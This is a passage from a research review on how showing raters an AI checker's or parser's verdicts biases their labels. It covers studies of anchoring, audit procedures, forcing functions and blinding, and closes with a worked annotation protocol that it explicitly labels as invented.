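Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Five trained students produced three answer keys for the same 360 sentences. For the first key, one student labelled each sentence from scratch and another corrected the labels. For the second and third, students corrected the output of Turbo and RBG respectively, two parsers (programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence). Students correcting labels did not know whether a person or a program had produced them. The table shows the share of words for which each parser correctly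 identified both the grammatical link and its type.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, corrected by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by people | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by people | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each outscored the other against the key made from its own output. Each also scored higher against the other's key than against the human key, because the parsers had some tendencies in common that differed from people's. Using one model to assist raters and testing another may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

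The corrected keys were also worse overall. Where a human key and a parser-based key differed, students who didn't know the source of either preferred the human label 57% to 64% of the time. Preferences were much closer to even when a reviewer had approved a choice that both parsers made, so some of what looked like shared bias may have been a reasonable alternative.

Berzak and colleagues call agreement that comes from a shared starting point "spurious". They cite a 1993 experiment by the makers of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of labelled sentences. Raters agreed on 92.8% of word classes when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected labels produced by software. The makers concluded that correcting software's labels made the final labels more consistent and better, and many later projects adopted the method.

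Evaluation can also become circular when the system under test uses the same AI judge that scores it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reordered the results of 60 search systems using UMBRELA, an AI judge of relevance, then scored the new rankings with UMBRELA's labels and with human ones. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 by the human labels. The two sets of labels differed on which system was better for 18% of pairs, up from about 8% before the reordering.

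The reordering did improve results when humans judged them. UMBRELA was therefore useful for building the search system, but could no longer test it reliably. The same could happen in claim checking. If developers use an automatic checker to revise a model's summaries, and raters then defer to that checker, the summaries will look more faithful than they are.

A milder problem arises when people label independently but an expert reviews only their disagreements with the model. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what a text reveals about its speaker, used such a review to produce its reference labels. With two possible labels, every change the expert makes brings a label into agreement with the model, so the model's score can only rise. As in the review of the Gray Zone labels, the expert never sees the mistakes that people and the model share.

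With p and q at 0.75, people and the model are both wrong on 6.25% of claims. Even if an expert settled every disagreement correctly, the model would therefore score 81.25% instead of its true 75%. Researchers could estimate this error and correct the score by also reviewing a random sample of agreements.

Tests of whether a model can replace raters also need independent labels. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a test that compares a model with at least three people on 50 to 100 items and checks whether the model matches the group as well as an individual does. The model would have an unfair advantage if those people had already seen its answers.

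### What to report besides agreement

Dietz and colleagues use the term "rubber-stamp effect" for people approving machine labels without proper scrutiny. They recommend measuring it by comparing fully manual labels with machine labels that people have checked, and by inserting wrong labels to see whether raters object. The comparison requires some unassisted raters, ideally on the same claims. Alongside agreement, a project could then report:

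- accuracy on claims where the verdict was right and, separately, where it was wrong
- how often assisted and unassisted raters matched the verdict
- agreement between assisted and unassisted raters
- the share of claims that each group labelled "not supported"
- the model's score against each group's labels

Only the first of these requires known answers. The others cannot prove that a particular rater deferred, but they can help distinguish copying from better judgement. In the earlier table, assisted raters agree with each other 76% of the time in both cases. Their agreement with an unassisted rater rises to 68% if their judgement has improved, but stays at 62.5% if they have only copied a model that is as accurate as an unassisted rater.

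That comparison measures accuracy more than independence, because copying a model that is more accurate than the raters would also improve the result. A project also needs to check how often raters match the model's verdict, which rises to 85% with copying but only 68% with better judgement. Even then, a large rise could mean that raters had good reasons to accept an accurate model's verdicts. The most direct test is how accurate raters are on claims where the model's verdict is wrong.

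Small pilots may be unable to detect these differences. To distinguish 62.5% agreement from 68%, a project would need roughly 1,200 claims per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but only about 100 to distinguish 68% from 85%. Heavy copying can therefore be detected with fairly few claims, while a study the size of most of those described here could miss a modest improvement in judgement.

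## Can experts audit a machine's verdicts better than they can label alone?

Most of the evidence so far favours hiding the model's verdict from raters, but this works only if raters can judge the claims without it. If the claims are too hard for them, their labels will be independent of the model but too often wrong to test it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for showing verdicts. It studies "deep research" reports, which AI systems write by searching the web and combining many sources.

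### Specialists working alone

The raters were doctoral students, each with a first-author publication in the area they checked. Each wrote six research questions in that area, had AI systems answer them, and picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. They labelled about 40 sentences per report, mostly sentences that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports in five fields, including public health and control theory. At three reports each, that implies only five raters.

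The experts compared each sentence with the scientific literature, so they judged truth more than faithfulness to a single source. They could label a sentence supported, contradicted or inconclusive. About a quarter of the sentences were hidden check items with known answers. The planned ratio was one supported claim to four unsupported ones, and the final test set had 23 true claims and 120 false ones.

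To make the false claims, Huang and colleagues edited real sentences from the reports, imitating mistakes they had seen AI systems make:

- In a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped two citations, so that each paper got credit for the other's finding.
- They changed a resistance gene's frequency from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300.
- A study had found that persistence was among the factors linked to language learners' listening scores. The edited sentence called it the primary factor.

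The researchers checked every edit by hand, which was manageable because they only had to confirm that it had introduced an error. For the true claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, and a language model and then a person checked that the cited source backed each one. The experts later saw the hidden claims and how the researchers had made them, and agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

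Working alone, the experts correctly labeled 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). They had reported high confidence, and they knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test. Since 120 of the hidden claims were planted errors, marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. The experts' score therefore mainly reflects how many planted errors they missed. They caught between 53% and 73% of these, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they labeled correctly. Their accuracy on ordinary claims, most of which were supported, could well have been higher.

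### How the audit works

Huang and colleagues' procedure, Audit-then-Score, starts from the experts' labels and reasons. A model then checks the same claims, and wherever it disagrees with the current label, it must submit its verdict with evidence and an explanation. An auditor compares the model's case with the existing reasons and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The researchers score the model only after updating the labels.

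The same experts acted as auditors for three rounds, each with a different AI agent. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, which plans searches, summarises the documents it finds and generates follow-up questions about them. The experts didn't know how good each agent was, and the instructions warned them that both the agents' verdicts and the experts' own labels contained mistakes.

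| Round | Experts' task | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of experts' total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Label alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | Audit SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | Audit DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | About 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Audit DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The first audit took just over half as long per claim as the original labelling, and later audits took about 30% as long. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better at auditing than at labelling in a single pass.

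Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article from the company behind the project, offers the explanation that an expert starting from a blank page has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases. Planted errors suit auditing. Few readers would notice that two citations had been swapped, but once an agent has pointed it out, anyone can confirm it by opening the papers.

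The advantage may be smaller for claims about one long document. If an agent disputes a "supported" label because the document never mentions the claim, it can't cite a passage as evidence. The auditor then has to search the document, just like an unassisted rater.

### Auditing or deference?

Experts who copied better and better agents would also have improved, so rising accuracy doesn't show whether the experts were auditing well or deferring. The paper's breakdown of individual decisions is more informative. The table below converts its percentages into numbers of hidden claims, and the totals match the first audit round.

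| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's first label right | 64 claims: all stayed right | 23 claims: 19 stayed right, 4 became wrong |
| Expert's first label wrong | 40 claims: 32 corrected, 8 stayed wrong | 16 claims: none corrected |

The agent was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%, and experts who accepted all its proposals would have scored the same. The actual experts scored 80.4%, because they accepted 80% of its correct proposals and only 17% of its incorrect ones. This gives them a relative AI reliance of 0.80 and a relative self-reliance of 0.83 on the measures Schemmer and colleagues proposed. These are good results, although the second is based on only 23 claims and the true rate could be between about 63% and 93%.

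The experts could have produced the same table without careful auditing, by calling a claim unsupported whenever either they or the agent had found fault with it. On false claims, which were most of the hidden claims, this rule would have corrected the experts' own misses and kept them from accepting the agent's. It would have done harm only by rejecting true claims, and the test had just 23 of those.

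Other figures in the paper suggest that the experts did not simply mark every disputed claim unsupported. In the first audit they had 361 claims to review, at least 241 of which were not planted errors. If all of these were disputed, as the paper implies, that habit would have left at least 241 of the 501 claims that were not planted errors marked unsupported. In the final labels, only about 135 (27%) were. The experts must therefore have settled many disputes in favour of "supported", though the 23 true claims are little evidence of how often they were right to do so.

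The later rounds are harder to interpret because the paper has no similar breakdown for them. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, compared with about 86% and 90.9% for the experts who audited it. But the agent's scores cover the whole test set, whose labels its own proposals had helped to change, while the experts' scores cover only the hidden claims. The experts' scores in the last two rounds also differ by just seven hidden claims. When an agent is nearly as accurate as the people auditing it, 143 hidden claims are too few to show whether they are checking its verdicts or copying them.

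Huang and colleagues also had the agents audit one another. In every pairing, the labels after the audit were more accurate on the hidden claims than the audited agent's original labels. A weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining the results of two separate searches.

### When experts could not tell which side was the machine's

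Two smaller tests in the same paper avoid this problem because the experts could not see which answer came from the machine. The first used SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had labelled using paper abstracts. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the human label on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 cases, the evidence supplied with the human label did not support that label. For the other 17, experts compared the two sides' evidence. They couldn't decide on seven, and chose the machine's side on four of the remaining ten.

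The second test used ExpertQA, in which specialists had rated sentences from AI-written answers. New experts relabelled 30 of the sentences that DeepFact-Eval and the original raters had labelled differently. They saw neither earlier label, and their labels matched DeepFact-Eval's on 28 of the 30.

The results may differ because SciFact's labels came with evidence and most of ExpertQA's did not, so the ExpertQA labels may have been worse. The experts in the second test could also use language models while deciding, so their judgements were not fully independent of AI. Even so, the result of 28 out of 30 supports the main argument for audits, that unaided specialists make many mistakes a good checker can find. The SciFact result is a reason to keep a person in charge of the decision, since experts rejected the machine's case more often than they accepted it.

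### Repeated exposure and the number of experts

The experts judged the same hidden claims up to four times. They weren't told the correct answers between rounds, but they became more familiar with the reports and the literature. They also knew the set contained tests, so they may have begun to recognise the planted errors. A second look can help even without a machine, as it did for the translators who revised their own error marks in the study by Riley and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had no group of experts who relabelled the claims without an agent, so nobody knows how much of the 30-point rise would have happened without one.

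The sample is also small. To test the improvement from the second audit to the third, the researchers repeatedly drew 15 reports at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. The gain was 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9. This method treats the reports as independent, but each expert had apparently checked three of them. With about five experts, one unusually good or bad auditor could have shifted the results noticeably.

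A month later, the experts relabelled the ordinary claims and matched their earlier decisions 92.7% of the time. They could see all the agents' verdicts while relabelling, so this tests their consistency but not whether they judged independently of the agents.

Finding more experts would have been hard. In a pilot, a single claim could take hours, and specialists from a slightly different area tended to defer to the main rater. The researchers concluded that second opinions from such specialists would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

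### Errors that the machine leaves unmarked

In the first audit, the expert and the agent were both wrong on 16 hidden claims, and the experts corrected none of them. As in the review of the Gray Zone labels, a label gets a second look only after a disagreement, though a later agent can still dispute a label that the expert and the first agent both got wrong.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found a related weakness in people who had not labelled the text first. They recruited 18 clinicians, most in their third or fourth year of medical school, to mark medical concepts in patients' notes and match each to an entry in a vocabulary of over 400,000 terms.

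In the first stage, the clinicians chose what to mark, and some of them then saw ten suggested entries for each concept. The suggestions cut the median time to find an entry from six seconds to three. When the right entry was missing from the list, clinicians usually noticed and searched for it, but they were less careful with concepts they expected the software to know. Where the researchers had removed the right entry from the list, clinicians correctly labelled 53% of the concepts on average, compared with 76% for the other groups.

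In the second stage, most clinicians received notes in which software had already marked and labelled many concepts. They accepted over 99% of the correct suggestions, but the median clinician also accepted 17% of the wrong labels, and individuals ranged from 8% to 58%. Ten clinicians accepted the label "persistence" for a patient's persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines that term as mental perseverance. Flagging some suggestions as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

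Clinicians who had the software's suggestions found fewer of the concepts it had not marked, a median of 58% compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Only three clinicians worked without suggestions, so comparing each clinician with their own earlier work is more reliable. The share of similar concepts that clinicians found fell by an average of 12% once they had suggestions, and rose by 4% for those who still had none. One clinician's share fell from 63% to 37%, despite reporting that they had double-checked for unmarked parts. Everyone who had suggestions said the suggestions made the remaining concepts easier to mark.

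These are omission errors. The drop was unrelated to how well someone had done in the first stage, and the clinician who accepted 58% of the wrong labels had been more accurate than average. A project therefore can't assume that its best unassisted raters will be its best auditors.

Overall, clinicians with suggestions found slightly more concepts than those without. Levy and colleagues consider this a good reason to use suggestions when the labels will directly inform decisions. They are more cautious about labels for training a model, because clinicians who see suggestions miss more of the concepts that the software missed. The same concern applies to labels for testing a model.

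### Experts who fill in a form with AI suggestions

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI alone, experts alone and experts with AI suggestions on annotation for the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks compiled from news reports. The experts first group articles that describe the same event, then fill in details such as the country, the weapon and the number of people killed.

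The best AI method exactly reproduced 203 of the 371 groups that experts had made from 500 articles, so it could not do the sorting alone. AI suggestions were more useful for filling in the details of 212 events, where they cut the experts' time by 25%. The experts used about 60% of the suggested values, from 40% for the exact location to 92% for the country.

Experts who had not seen the suggestions gave the same answer as the AI more than 55% of the time, so seeing them seems to have changed only a modest share of answers. This figure is not exactly comparable with the adoption rate, because it counts answers that software classed as matching the AI's, not suggestions that experts adopted. The experts also agreed with one another more when they had suggestions, but this may be because they copied them.

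The models made their worst mistakes when an article did not contain the information. Most of the models tested recognised only about a quarter of these cases and made up a value for the rest. These cases resemble claims that a source document never mentions. Gu and colleagues report how much time the suggestions saved and how often experts used them, but not, in their main results, how many of the invented values the experts kept.

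## Which changes to the task keep raters' judgements independent?

Seeing the machine's argument can help an expert find errors, but only if the expert weighs it instead of accepting it. Researchers have tried to encourage this by delaying the verdict, adding steps to the task, warning raters and paying them for accuracy. Evaluation projects can also take the simpler step of hiding the verdict.

### Deciding before the verdict appears

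People who see a suggested answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Raters who have to choose a label before they see the model's verdict have their own judgement to compare it with. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision so that people think it through. The idea comes from medicine, where such steps include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

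Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions with 199 crowd workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Under the forcing functions, others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The table gives the results for finding the ingredient, with the three forcing functions combined.

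| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions more than tripled accuracy where the AI was wrong, but workers with no AI still did far better on the same meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, because forcing functions also lowered accuracy where the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% (calculated from the averages), which cancelled most of the gain. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

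Workers found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) and liked them slightly less, though the second difference was not significant. Workers who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong, so raters' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the approach in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags and confidence scores from the start, and eight saw them only after entering their own diagnoses. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. They also agreed with one another more (a kappa of 0.55 against 0.49), as one would expect if the flags drew people towards the same answers.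 Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so deciding first took no measurable extra time.

The radiologists who made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's flags made little use of them afterwards. They revised only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the flags, and they rated the AI less useful than the other group did. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. Such underreliance would be a loss in a clinic, but it matters less in evaluation, because a project can keep the independent label a rater gives before seeing the verdict, whatever the rater does next.

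Raters might take less care over a first label if they know they will get help afterwards. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) offered people bonuses for correct answers given before they saw advice as well as after, so they had a reason to try the first time.

### Delayed and optional verdicts

In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues combined several forcing functions in a task very close to claim checking. People in legal jobs decided whether a non-disclosure agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. They could reveal the verdict of a small model trained for the task, but only after a random delay of at least 30 seconds, and they had to wait at least 90 seconds before moving on. They also had to answer a multiple-choice question about each agreement.

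Where reported, participants revealed the model's verdict for an average of 3.3 to 3.8 of their six statements. But when the model was wrong, participants were right at most 28% of the time, and when both participant and model were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in at least 80% of cases.

This is only weak evidence of heavy deference. The researchers tested five versions of the task and, judging by the percentages, each had only about 30 judgements on statements the model got wrong. Some of the gold labels may also be wrong. In a follow-up using only statements the model had apparently got wrong, one of the researchers rechecked 29 answers and changed 11 of the gold labels. This raised the participants' F1 score on those statements from 34.9% to 79.4%, but the researcher changed a label only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning, which favoured the participants. Every version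 included the delay, so the study can't isolate its effect.

Making the verdict optional also lets raters choose which claims they label independently, without seeing it, and they may well choose the easy ones. A project that uses this design should record each time a rater reveals the verdict, and analyse labels given with and without it separately.

### Extra steps for checking AI-drafted text

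In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 employees of the researchers' company edited AI-drafted answers to questions about leave, travel and benefits. Each question came with a reference document, averaging 555 words. Half of the drafts contained information that the document did not support. For half of their eight tasks, participants had to complete or use one of three added features:

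- writing their own answer before seeing the draft
- reading the document before seeing the rest of the task
- viewing highlights on the parts of the document most similar to the draft

None of these features significantly reduced the harm from false drafts. On a quality measure based on six yes-or-no questions, final answers averaged 4.34 when the draft was false and 5.77 when it was sound. Ashktorab and colleagues write that the features improved quality overall, but that effect was not significant either (p = 0.079). There was little room for improvement, since participants used text from only 13% of the false drafts, compared with 92% of the sound ones.

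Writing an answer before seeing the draft did not always stop participants from accepting its false claims. One participant replied that they did not have the information, then saw the draft and switched to its false claim that the customer had to sign up for benefits with a new employer. Others kept a false draft and added the correct answer after it, even though the two conflicted. Some complained that writing first was more work, that reading first was repetitive and that the highlights usually missed the answer.

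The extra work may also have affected other tasks. On tasks where the write-first group did not have to write first, they used the draft 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlight group on tasks without highlights (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that the write-first participants were compensating for their earlier effort. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites this study as evidence that forcing functions may worsen automation bias, a stronger claim than these figures support.

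### Selecting the supporting passage

A project can require raters to select the passage that justifies each label, as the freelancers who worked on *VeriTrail* did. Raters then have to find some text before they can accept a model's verdict, and a second person can check the label quickly. However, the effect on deference is largely untested, and if software has already highlighted a passage, a rater can select it without reading it.

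The requirement can also bias the labels if it applies to only one answer, as the typing step for rejected figures did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. They compare this to surveys, where people learn to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions. If only "supported" requires a passage, a rater in a hurry has a reason to choose "not supported". A fairer rule would require similar work for either answer. For a claim the document never mentions, raters could select the closest passage and list the search terms they tried.

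### Warnings, feedback and pay

Bo and colleagues tested warnings on 400 people, who answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. After giving their own answers, participants saw advice from GPT-4o, which was deliberately wrong half the time on the LSAT questions. Some saw the advice alone. Others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with uncertain words highlighted in red, or with the final answer removed so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

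The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the LSAT questions, and no change did so on the jars. Highlighting uncertain words and removing the answer both made people follow good advice less often by some measures, which is underreliance again. Final accuracy did not differ significantly on either task.

Each person answered only four questions, so the study didn't test whether a warning still works after 100 claims. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes. In the DeepMind experiments by Jain and colleagues, every display carried a warning, and raters still followed the checker when it was wrong.

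Feedback has had mixed results. In the study of non-disclosure agreements, telling participants the right answer after each decision raised their accuracy from about 77% to 84% in cases where the model was right. The model was wrong too rarely to show whether feedback also helped in those cases. Feedback requires known answers, reveals the check items and teaches raters any mistakes in the answer key. It therefore suits training better than the main round of labelling.

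Bonuses for accuracy did little to reduce overreliance in experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Beck and colleagues. Beck's team suggests that the task was too hard for extra effort to help, or that raters saw the £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, as too small or too hard to earn.

Neither study tested what happens when a project stops rewarding speed. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that workers who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Paying by the hour removes one reason to rush. A bonus for catching wrong verdicts might work better than one for overall accuracy, which a rater can earn by copying a good model, but nobody appears to have tested this.

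### Hiding the verdict

Blinding means hiding information that could influence raters' labels. Unlike the other remedies, it doesn't depend on raters resisting a verdict they have seen. When the purpose is to test an automatic judge, raters must not see its label or anything that reveals it.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) used blinding in *The Personalization Mirage*, a study of made-up user profiles. They gave AI models three facts about a person and asked for personalised text, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Claude Opus 4.7 then classified each of the 143,616 resulting claims as grounded in the facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or a fabrication.

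To validate the judge, one rater labelled 400 of these claims, 100 from each of the judge's classes. The rater had the same evidence as the judge (the three facts, the request and the claim). The form hid the judge's label and reasoning, and the name of the model that wrote the claim. Sun and colleagues also shuffled the claims, since a block of 100 from one class could have given the labels away. The rater agreed with the judge on 89.8% of claims, with a kappa of 0.863.

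The blind labels also showed that the judge was too lenient more often than too strict. The rater found no basis for 14 of the 100 claims that the judge had called reasonable inferences, but accepted only 6 of the 200 that the judge had called stereotypes or fabrications. Applied to the full set, these rates would raise the share of unsupported claims from 41.6% to about 45.5%. However, there was only one rater, so some of the disagreements may be the rater's mistakes.

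If the model judge saw only a few passages retrieved from a long document, raters need the whole document to find what the search missed.

Leaving information out of the form is safer than asking raters to ignore it. For *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an outside rater compared answers from two versions of an experiment, using a file that left out the version names and the results of an automatic filter. Highlights can also reveal a verdict, for example if their colour shows whether the checker found support.

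In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two raters first checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 short texts, then labelled without seeing the model's answers. Blind labelling took about 50% longer and lowered agreement slightly, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts. That may be sensible when the aim is to correct labels quickly, but when the aim is to test the model, blind labelling is worth the extra time because it keeps the raters' labels independent.

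### Comparing raters with and without the verdict

To find out how much a verdict changes the labels, a project can randomly assign raters to see it or not and have both groups judge the same claims. The effect is then:

effect of the verdict = share of labels matching it when shown − share matching it when hidden

Without random assignment, one group might contain the more careful raters. Using the same claims for each group ensures that none has easier ones, a possibility that weakened the TREC study by Thakur and colleagues. The project should again separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

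In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 24% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by at least four out of five workers when the workers saw no suggestions, compared with 56% to 65% when they did.

A project could instead have every rater work both with and without verdicts. This removes differences between individuals from the comparison, but habits from one condition may carry over to the other, as may have happened with the write-first step. Using separate groups avoids this but requires more raters, because one unusually trusting person can distort a small group's average.

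### A worked protocol for 400 claims

The following protocol and its results are invented for illustration. A team wants to know how accurately an automatic checker judges AI-written summaries of a 60-page report, and whether showing raters the checker's verdicts would distort their labels. It has 18 raters to label 400 claims as "supported" or "not supported". It randomly assigns 12 raters to work without the verdicts and six to work with them.

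| Claims | Number | What the 12 blind raters see | What the six other raters see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, blind only | 240 | Full report with highlights | Not assigned to them |
| Ordinary, for comparison | 140 | Full report with highlights | The same, plus the checker's verdict |
| Wrong-verdict checks | 20 | Full report with highlights | The same, plus a verdict known to be wrong |

Three blind raters judge each of the 400 claims, and three of the other raters judge each of the 160 claims in the last two rows. That makes 1,200 blind labels and 480 assisted ones, or 100 and 80 per rater. At 212 seconds per label, the average in the study of non-disclosure agreements, the work takes about 99 hours. A team that doesn't plan to show verdicts could leave out the assisted labels and save 28 hours.

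The main labels come from raters who see highlighted evidence but not the model's verdict, a form of assistance that did no measurable harm in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. Raters also get the full report, because raters in the study by Krishna and colleagues often needed to look beyond the highlights. The highlights come from different software than the checker uses, to avoid the problem in LongSciVerify, where the raters and the metric under test relied on the same kind of search. The team doesn't use the checker's confidence to decide which claims go to raters, since that would leave its confident mistakes untested.

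The 140 comparison claims are a random sample, and about 100 are enough to detect heavy copying, according to the earlier estimate. The 20 checks are 12.5% of the assisted raters' work, close to the 12 per 100 that Zouhar and colleagues used. Ten of the checks are false claims marked "supported" and ten are true claims marked "not supported". For five of each kind, the decisive passage is outside the highlights. Several people confirm the answers beforehand, because Baltay and colleagues found that a new answer key could halve the measured rate of overreliance.

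The team gives raters feedback only during training and pays them by the hour. Each assisted rater sees ten checks, and the team retests anyone who catches three or fewer, which is the threshold calculated earlier for detecting heavy deference.

| Invented result | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the checker's verdict (140 claims) | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong-verdict checks caught (20 claims) | 70% | 42% |

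Seeing the verdict raised matches by 8 points and lowered the catch rate by 28 points. Under the simple model of deference used earlier, raters deferred on 40% of claims (1 − 0.42 / 0.70). The 28-point drop has a margin of error of at least 17 points, because each group had 60 labels and raters differ. The team reports this margin, along with separate catch rates for the two kinds of error and for decisive passages inside and outside the highlights.

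To score the checker, the team sets aside the 20 checks and takes the majority vote of the blind raters on the other 380 claims. Suppose the checker matches the vote on 323 claims and differs on 57. A specialist reviews all 57, plus a random 60 of the 323 matches. The specialist sees the passages each side relied on, but not the labels or which side was the machine's. This step follows the audits by Huang and colleagues, whose experts corrected many of their own mistakes after seeing an agent's evidence. By contrast, the radiologists, who saw only flags and scores, rarely changed their minds.

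If the specialist sides with the checker on 27 of the 57 disagreements and finds that both sides were wrong on 3 of the 60 matches, the team can calculate three scores:

| How the team scores the checker | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Against the blind majority vote | 323 / 380 | 85% |
| After reviewing only the disagreements | (323 + 27) / 380 | 92% |
| After also correcting for shared mistakes | (323 + 27 − 16) / 380 | 88% |

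The sample's 5% rate of shared mistakes, applied to all 323 matches, gives the figure of 16. The team reports all three scores, with the last as its best estimate. Sixty matches is a small sample, so the true score could be from about 80% to 91%. If the specialist reviewed 200 matches and found the same rate of shared mistakes, the range would narrow to about 84% to 90%.
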